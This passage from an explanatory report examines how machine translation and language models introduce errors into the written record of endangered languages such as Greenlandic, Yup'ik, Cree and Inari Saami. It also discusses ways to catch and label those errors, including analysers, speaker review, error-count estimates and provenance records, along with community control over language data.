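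The Yiddish study comes closest to showing the harm in a model's writing. Katz and colleagues report that general models often write Yiddish that is too German or reads like a translation, and that their own model, trained on the cleaner collection, writes more naturally. However, their model was also trained on much more Yiddish, so the improvement may come from the quantity of text as well as its quality.

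None of these studies traced a wrong word from a web page in a rare language into a later model's output. Researchers could measure the harm directly by training two copies of a model on the same genuine text, adding machine-translated pages to one copy's training data, and having speakers compare what the two write. Until someone does this, the claim that errors on the web reach later models' output in a language like Greenlandic remains an inference, though a reasonable one, since models learn the patterns in their training text.

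### The Alaska disaster notices

People can publish nonsense in a rare language without using a model. After a storm damaged western Alaska in September 2022, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) issued information about aid in Yup'ik and Iñupiaq, two of the state's Indigenous languages. Speakers found it unintelligible. Some of the phrases came from old folklore texts, and one passage described a husband as a skinny polar bear. According to an Associated Press report of January 2023, FEMA had paid a California company for the translations and dismissed it when the errors were discovered.

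Nobody has shown that the company used a language model to produce the 2022 notices, and copying phrases from a book doesn't require one. Concern about AI arose after Typhoon Halong struck the region in October 2025, but it was about how agencies might translate new information, so it isn't evidence of how the earlier notices were produced.

The case is still relevant to the spread of errors because a crawler has no way to determine who wrote a page or why. The notices looked like Yup'ik to anyone who couldn't read it, and they came from a government agency, which many filters would count in their favor. They also show how genuine documentation can become false text, since whoever reused the folklore evidently couldn't read it.

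### Why archive errors are hard to undo

Yup'ik has thousands of speakers, who rejected the notices as soon as they read them. The folklore texts were also still available, so a linguist could identify where the phrases came from. A language with a handful of elderly speakers may have neither safeguard.

An error in an archive stays there until someone has a reason to doubt it. If Gemini's translation of the Fulfulde word for "fever" as "frog" got into a deposit, any of the millions of Fulfulde speakers could correct it. When nobody speaks a language fluently any more, readers learn what its words mean from the archive. A later linguist can correct a wrong vowel by listening to a recording, but a recording helps less with a wrong translation, since the sound of a word doesn't reveal its meaning. Old written notes, like those that Austin describes from Australia, have no recording to go back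 to.

Errors become even harder to correct once they are copied. A dictionary may take the wrong meaning from a glossed text, a textbook may take it from the dictionary, and a chatbot may learn it from both. Someone who checks the archive against these three sources will find that all four agree, although only the archive has any connection to a speaker. They would need to know where each source got the meaning to notice this.

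Archives also exist to preserve material unchanged. An archivist can add a corrected version of a transcript, but people who downloaded or cited the old one may never hear of it. Web text also persists in copies. Wehr could delete Greenlandic articles from Wikipedia, but not from the copies that crawlers had already made, and Thompson and colleagues were still analysing pages from 2017 in a 2024 paper. A developer can't simply delete a page from a trained model, and may have to retrain it to be sure the error is gone.

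The hardest errors to undo may be those that people have learned. Community members reviving a language from books and apps may learn a wrong form and pass it on to their children. The form is then arguably part of the language, and the community should decide whether to keep it. But a linguist who later records it from a speaker could easily mistake it for evidence of how earlier generations spoke.

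## Ways to keep errors out of the record

Stopping an error before it reaches an archive or a training collection is much easier than removing it afterwards. Linguists can run automatic checks on a machine draft, ask a speaker to review it, and record where each line came from. Every check misses some kinds of plausible error, and the errors that pass one check are often the most likely to pass the next.

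### Checking words against a dictionary or analyser

A computer can look up every word of a draft in seconds. As with the Cree books, a dictionary catches invented words and an analyser also catches wrong inflections, but neither catches a real word used with the wrong meaning.

Catching mistakes that involve several words takes a grammar checker, and even a good one misses some. In Pirinen and Wiechetek's North Sámi test (Association for Computational Linguistics volume), the rule-based checker GramDivvun missed a verb that didn't agree with its plural subject. It also changed a correct name, Hijiri, to Hiiri.

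Word checks also flag correct words. *Do Rule-Based Tools Help LLMs Translate Endangered Uralic Languages* reports that, in literary text by human translators, the analysers recognised 91% of the words in Udmurt and between 95% and 99% in Komi-Zyrian, Moksha, Erzya and Finnish. Most of the unrecognised words are probably correct, so a linguist who deleted every word the Udmurt analyser rejected could lose nearly a tenth of a good text. It is safer to have a person review the words that the check flags.

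A model can also consult such tools while it works. In the same study, Qwen3.8-27B, a freely available model, translated the same 272 sentences into English under three conditions, and an expert linguist judged every translation. The linguist accepted 13 translations made without help, 43 made with dictionary entries and analyses in the prompt, and 55 made when the model could look words up itself, which still left 217 wrong. The Komi-Zyrian for "Dear, precious mother!" became "Donna, dear mother!", because the model took the capitalised word for "dear" to be a name. Of the 31 models tested, 14 never called a tool, and half of the calls from the others specified a language that the tools didn't support.

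### Leaving doubtful words blank

A system can leave a word blank when its confidence is below a threshold. *Massively Multilingual Joint Segmentation and Glossing* describes a plan to filter PolyGloss's glosses this way and let linguists accept, reject or edit the rest inside ELAN or FLEx. The filter should catch many of the model's unsure guesses, but it lets through confident mistakes, which may well include grammar carried over from a better-known language. A strict threshold also discards many correct answers, as the simulation by Yona and colleagues showed.

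Linguists can use a model's confidence to choose which items to check first. At a three-day workshop in 2023, linguists working on Blackfoot and Dënë Sųłıné, two Indigenous languages of North America, learned to train small models on their own data. In an Association for Computational Linguistics volume, Kriukova, Schmirler and colleagues describe a cycle in which linguists annotate new examples selected using the model's probabilities, then retrain the model. This makes good use of linguists' limited time, but if they check only uncertain items, they will miss errors the model made with high confidence. Checking a random sample of confident items as well would show how common those errors are.

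### Comparing several outputs

Asking a model the same question twice catches unstable guesses, such as the Cree verb that ChatGPT first translated as "to run" and then as "to play". A second model may catch more errors, unless both make the same mistake, such as writing Kannada *naanu* in a Tulu sentence.

Linguists can also choose among several glosses suggested by a model. *Prompt and circumstance* (2025) had a language model propose three glosses for each word. If somebody always picked the best of the three, the result would beat the winning system of an earlier glossing competition in every language tested except Arapaho and Natugu. This is an upper limit, because the researchers used the correct gloss to make the choice. A linguist still learning the language might pick the gloss that best fits the translation even if it is wrong, and sometimes none of the three is right.

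### Marking machine drafts

Marking a text as a machine draft lets readers know that nobody has checked it, though it doesn't catch errors. The mark needs to be on each line, since people who search a corpus often see a single sentence without the rest of the file. In ELAN, for example, a linguist can keep the machine transcript on a separate tier from the checked one.

A general label such as "AI-assisted" is much less useful than a specific one, because it could cover both a transcript that a speaker has corrected word by word and one that nobody has read. Labels also disappear easily, for instance when someone copies translations into a word list and leaves out the column that lists their sources.

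### Review by a speaker

In an invented example, a model writes a 1,000-word draft with 200 wrong words. Of these, 80 are forms that don't exist and 120 are real words used wrongly. An analyser flags all 80 non-existent forms, but also wrongly flags 40 (5%) of the 800 correct words. A speaker who reads the draft notices 90% of the non-existent forms but only 60% of the wrongly used words, because those sound natural. She corrects every error that she notices or the analyser flags, and adds no new mistakes.

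| Checks | Non-existent forms left | Wrongly used words left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Analyser, with flagged errors corrected | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Speaker | 8 | 48 | 56 |
| Analyser and speaker | 0 | 48 | 48 |

After both checks, 4.8% of the words are still wrong. The analyser finds 40% of the errors, but it removes only eight more than the speaker would alone, because she would have noticed most of the non-existent forms anyway. Multiplying the two overall miss rates, 60% for the analyser and 28% for the speaker, gives an estimate of 34 remaining errors, which is too low.

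The result depends heavily on the reviewer. With the analyser's help, a speaker who noticed 90% of the wrongly used words would leave 12 errors, and a learner who noticed 20% would leave 96. Both texts could be labelled "checked". Reviewers also need the recording or source text, because without it a fluent sentence that nobody said will look fine.

Projects seldom know their reviewers' detection rates, but two people who check the same text separately can estimate how many errors it contains. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. If the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ errors, and m of these are the same, then

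estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose each reviewer finds 72 of the 120 wrongly used words, with 43 found by both. The estimated total is 121. Together they found 101, so about 20 remain.

The method assumes that an error missed by one reviewer is no harder than usual for the other to find. Plausible errors probably break this assumption, since a sentence that sounds natural to one speaker tends to sound natural to another. If each reviewer found 72 errors and 60 of them were the same, the estimated total would fall to 86, and the reviewers would think only two errors remained when 36 did.

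### Whether correcting a draft saves time

In *How Well Does Active Learning Actually Work?* (2009), Jason Baldridge and Alexis Palmer timed how long it took to correct suggested glosses. *Interdisciplinary Research in Conversation* cites their experiment as evidence that correcting them is faster than glossing from scratch, but the non-expert in the experiment gained more from the suggestions than the expert, who gained little.

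The Nasal project provides a small but careful comparison of transcribing from scratch and correcting Whisper's draft. Billings and McDonnell chose two excerpts of two and a half minutes each, one from a conversation and one from a session on word meanings. Their two co-authors from the community transcribed each excerpt both ways, correcting the draft first for one excerpt and starting from scratch first for the other.

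Correcting a transcript was faster than transcribing from scratch in all four tests, saving an average of 22% of the time. The savings were 11% and 22% when the transcribers corrected first, and 23% and 32% when they had already transcribed the excerpt once. If an hour of recording takes 40 hours to transcribe, the average saving would spare the Nasal team about 600 hours of work on the 70 hours of recordings it has waiting.

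The drafts were poor by the usual measure, with 54% and 60% of words wrong, but only about 21% of characters were wrong, so most corrections involved a single letter or word. The transcribers preferred correcting drafts because they didn't have to listen to the audio as many times. Listening less could also make them miss errors, and the test didn't compare the accuracy of the finished transcripts. Taguchi and colleagues likewise report that drafts made transcribing Ikema faster and less tiring.

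Glossing has gone less well. Three specialists found GlossLM's drafts slower to correct than glossing from scratch, and all three objected that the drafts didn't show how words divide into morphemes. For the Arapaho specialist, this was the main reason not to use the system, even though it scored 79 out of 100 on chrF++ for that linguist's own sentences. The researchers didn't time anyone, so the finding about speed rests on three people's impressions. In response, GlossLM's developers added the divisions in PolyGloss.

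The Kotiria specialist suggested labelling about a dozen of the most common grammatical morphemes by hand to guide the system. A rule that Kotiria has no person prefixes would have removed another repeated mistake. All three linguists mentioned Toolbox, an older program that can't handle new words but suggests only analyses already recorded in the project's own database.

Wrong glosses may also take more thought to correct than misspelled words. *Boosting the Capabilities of Compact Models in Low-Data Contexts* (2024) classifies a glossing system's errors and describes about 19% of them as likely to be easy for people to correct, such as 3S written for 3.S. More often, the system wrote a grammatical label in place of an ordinary meaning, or the reverse.

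Even a helpful system may go unused. *Interdisciplinary Research in Conversation* describes earlier work that attributes this to poor compatibility with linguists' software, conflicting incentives and a lack of shared training. Shandilya and colleagues add that many systems exist only as unmaintained code that is hard to run.

### How suggestions affect judgement

A suggestion can change what a reviewer decides as well as how long the decision takes. A 2025 study by Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, cited by Shandilya and colleagues, found that a language model's suggestions don't necessarily make annotators faster or more accurate. The study used subjective tasks, so it is only indirect evidence about glossing, where many answers are clearly right or wrong.

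Little direct evidence shows whether novices accept more wrong glosses than experts. They probably do, because rejecting a gloss requires knowing a better one. If the 2009 result holds more widely, the people who save the most time with suggestions are also the least able to judge them. An experiment could test whether novices accept more errors by giving both groups some sentences with draft glosses and some without, planting known errors in the drafts, and counting the errors in the finished work.

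### What GlossAssist records

GlossAssist, which Shandilya and colleagues presented in June 2026, could supply some of the missing data. It shows CWoMP's proposed morphemes and glosses one word at a time, next to the dictionary entries and grammar rules retrieved for the sentence. The linguist accepts, rejects or edits each proposal, and the software logs every decision with the time and the morpheme. A separate page shows the average time per sentence, the overall accuracy of the predictions and the number of decisions. The developers have described what the log contains but have not yet published results from linguists using the tool.

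The log can show how often linguists accept a suggestion, but not how often they are right to. If 80 of 100 glosses are correct, and a tired linguist accepts all 80 plus 10 wrong ones, software that counts accepted glosses as correct will report an accuracy of 90%. A second linguist would have to check a sample of the accepted glosses to estimate how many are wrong. Very quick decisions on rare morphemes might also indicate mistakes.

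The system also adds accepted glosses to its list of morphemes unless the linguist switches this off, so a wrong gloss, once accepted, can reappear in later sentences. Shandilya and colleagues are working on visual warnings for low confidence and for words probably missing from the list.

### Keeping provenance through to the archive

Provenance is a record of who or what produced each piece of data, and who checked it. For the Fulfulde word that Gemini translated as "frog", an invented record might look like this:

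| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Recording 14, at 3 minutes 12 seconds |
| Machine translation | "frog" |
| Produced by | Name and version of the model, with the date |
| Current translation | "fever" |
| Changed by | Name of the linguist, with the date |
| Confirmed by | Name or code of a speaker who heard the recording |

A record can label each line with its source and whether a speaker has confirmed it. If a researcher later learns that a model confuses two words, they can then search for every unconfirmed line that model produced. The labels also show when a dictionary, a textbook and an archive match only because all three copied the same machine translation. They don't help with an error that nobody has reason to suspect.

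Published rules on machine-made deposits in language archives are hard to find. The Endangered Languages Project, a website that hosts language materials, states that it works with human writers and editors, and it forbids the use of its materials to train language models. It issued the statement after false claims that it was developing such models appeared in posts that seemed to be AI-generated. The ban protects recordings and texts from unwanted use, but a linguist who deposits machine glosses also needs to know how to label them.

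404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that Wikipedia's editors adopted new policies and restricted several contributors who were paid to translate articles with AI. Some translations had swapped sources or contained unsourced sentences, and others had paragraphs based on unrelated material. Such rules work only where enough editors can read the language, and the Greenlandic edition had only one active administrator.

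The First Peoples' Cultural Council in British Columbia (FPCC, 2026) warns that false information does the most harm to languages with few fluent speakers, and that communities don't hear enough about the risks of handing over their data. Its examples include the AI-generated vocabulary books and the Alaska disaster notices. It describes the notices as believed to be AI-translated, but nobody has established that they were.

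### The Inari Saami Wikipedia

A Wikipedia edition can do well with very few speakers. Inari Saami, a language of northern Finland, had about 400 to 450 speakers (Brecciaroli 2021, *The Inari Saami Wikipedia*), compared with roughly 60,000 for Greenlandic. The Inari Saami Language Association started the edition mainly to give pupils at the local Inari Saami school material for their assignments. Students write articles for it as part of their courses.

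Wikimedia Norge's *From the incubator to the world* (2020) reports that by the launch, seven or eight people had worked on the trial version, in a community where everyone knows each other, and that Fabrizio Brecciaroli had been writing for it every day since February. By March 2025 the edition had 6,050 articles, according to Zinna's *How do you save a language from extinction?* (2025).

Brecciaroli is an Italian who learned Inari Saami through a university course, so the edition doesn't rely only on native speakers. But its writers know the language and have readers nearby who can point out mistakes. Most writers of the Greenlandic edition had neither advantage. These accounts describe who writes the articles but don't measure how many errors the articles contain.

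Wikimedia requires sustained work by several people and a translated interface before it opens a new edition. These conditions show that a community exists, but they don't test its grammar. The University of Tartu in Estonia has built a machine translation system that covers Inari Saami, so someone who doesn't know the language could now write articles with it. The association is developing a spell-checker and a grammar checker with the Arctic University of Norway.

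### Disagreements over use and control

Supporters of machine drafts and generated text point to the size of the task. Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?* counts over 6,000 living languages that mainstream devices and software don't support, and linguists and speakers working by hand will probably never cover them all. *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Language Preservation* (2025) proposes using language models to create archives, teaching materials and linguistic tools for such languages, in cooperation with their communities. Shimoji argues more narrowly that automation gives linguists more time with the remaining speakers.

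The evidence is better for the narrower case. A transcriber can check a draft against the recording, as the Nasal team did, but a sentence that a model made up in Hitu has no recording to check it against. According to the Stanford paper, many languages also need basic digital support before anyone can collect training data for them.

The linguist Steven Bird wants tools that fit the way people already work. In *Sparse Transcription* (2021), he proposed that people first transcribe the words they recognise and return to the rest later, instead of writing down every sound from the start. The words they don't recognise stay as visible gaps, whereas a speech recognition model would guess at them. *Interdisciplinary Research in Conversation* cites his later work when it warns that researchers may take data or prestige from communities without serving them.

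Indigenous technologists put control of data first. The data licence of Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, is named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship. In *Big Tech Colon-AI-lism* (2026), an episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Te Hiku's chief technology officer, Keoni Mahelona, discussed research that follows communities' own expertise, norms and goals. Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports a similar view from the technologist Amber Craig, who wants data to stay under Māori control and sees information as a living treasure that people look after rather than own.

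Some go further and claim the right to keep a language out of models altogether. AIthropology Lab's *A language is not an event* (2026) makes this argument, citing Indigenous activists in Mexico and the work of Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil. Others want to set the terms of use. In October 2026, UNESCO published the conclusions of a meeting it organised with Microsoft and The GovLab. According to AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026), the conclusions centre on "data commons", in which communities decide who may use their language data and how. CBC News' *Be wary of AI-generated content on Indigenous cultures, say experts* (2026) reports that some First Nations in Canada are turning to AI systems they curate and control themselves.

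Community control lets people who know the language stop a bad text before publication, but they still have to find the errors. Cree speakers had no such power over the books on Amazon. A community with no fluent speakers left could reject a text but might not be able to tell whether it was wrong.

Critics doubt that the benefits are worth the risk. *Dying Languages Won't Be Saved by AI* (Thorbecke, 2025) questions technology companies' hopes of slowing language loss. Ross Perlin, co-director of the Endangered Language Alliance, argues in *AI Won't Protect Endangered Languages* (The Dial, 2024) that the most pressing need is basic research driven by communities. He accepts that larger communities may make good use of language models, but fears that the models could overwhelm smaller communities and fix a single version of a flexible spoken language.

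Perlin's example is Seke, a language with about 700 speakers that comes from five villages in Nepal. Seke has no dictionary for checking a model's words and no agreed spelling for checking a transcript, so its speakers would have to do nearly all the checking themselves.
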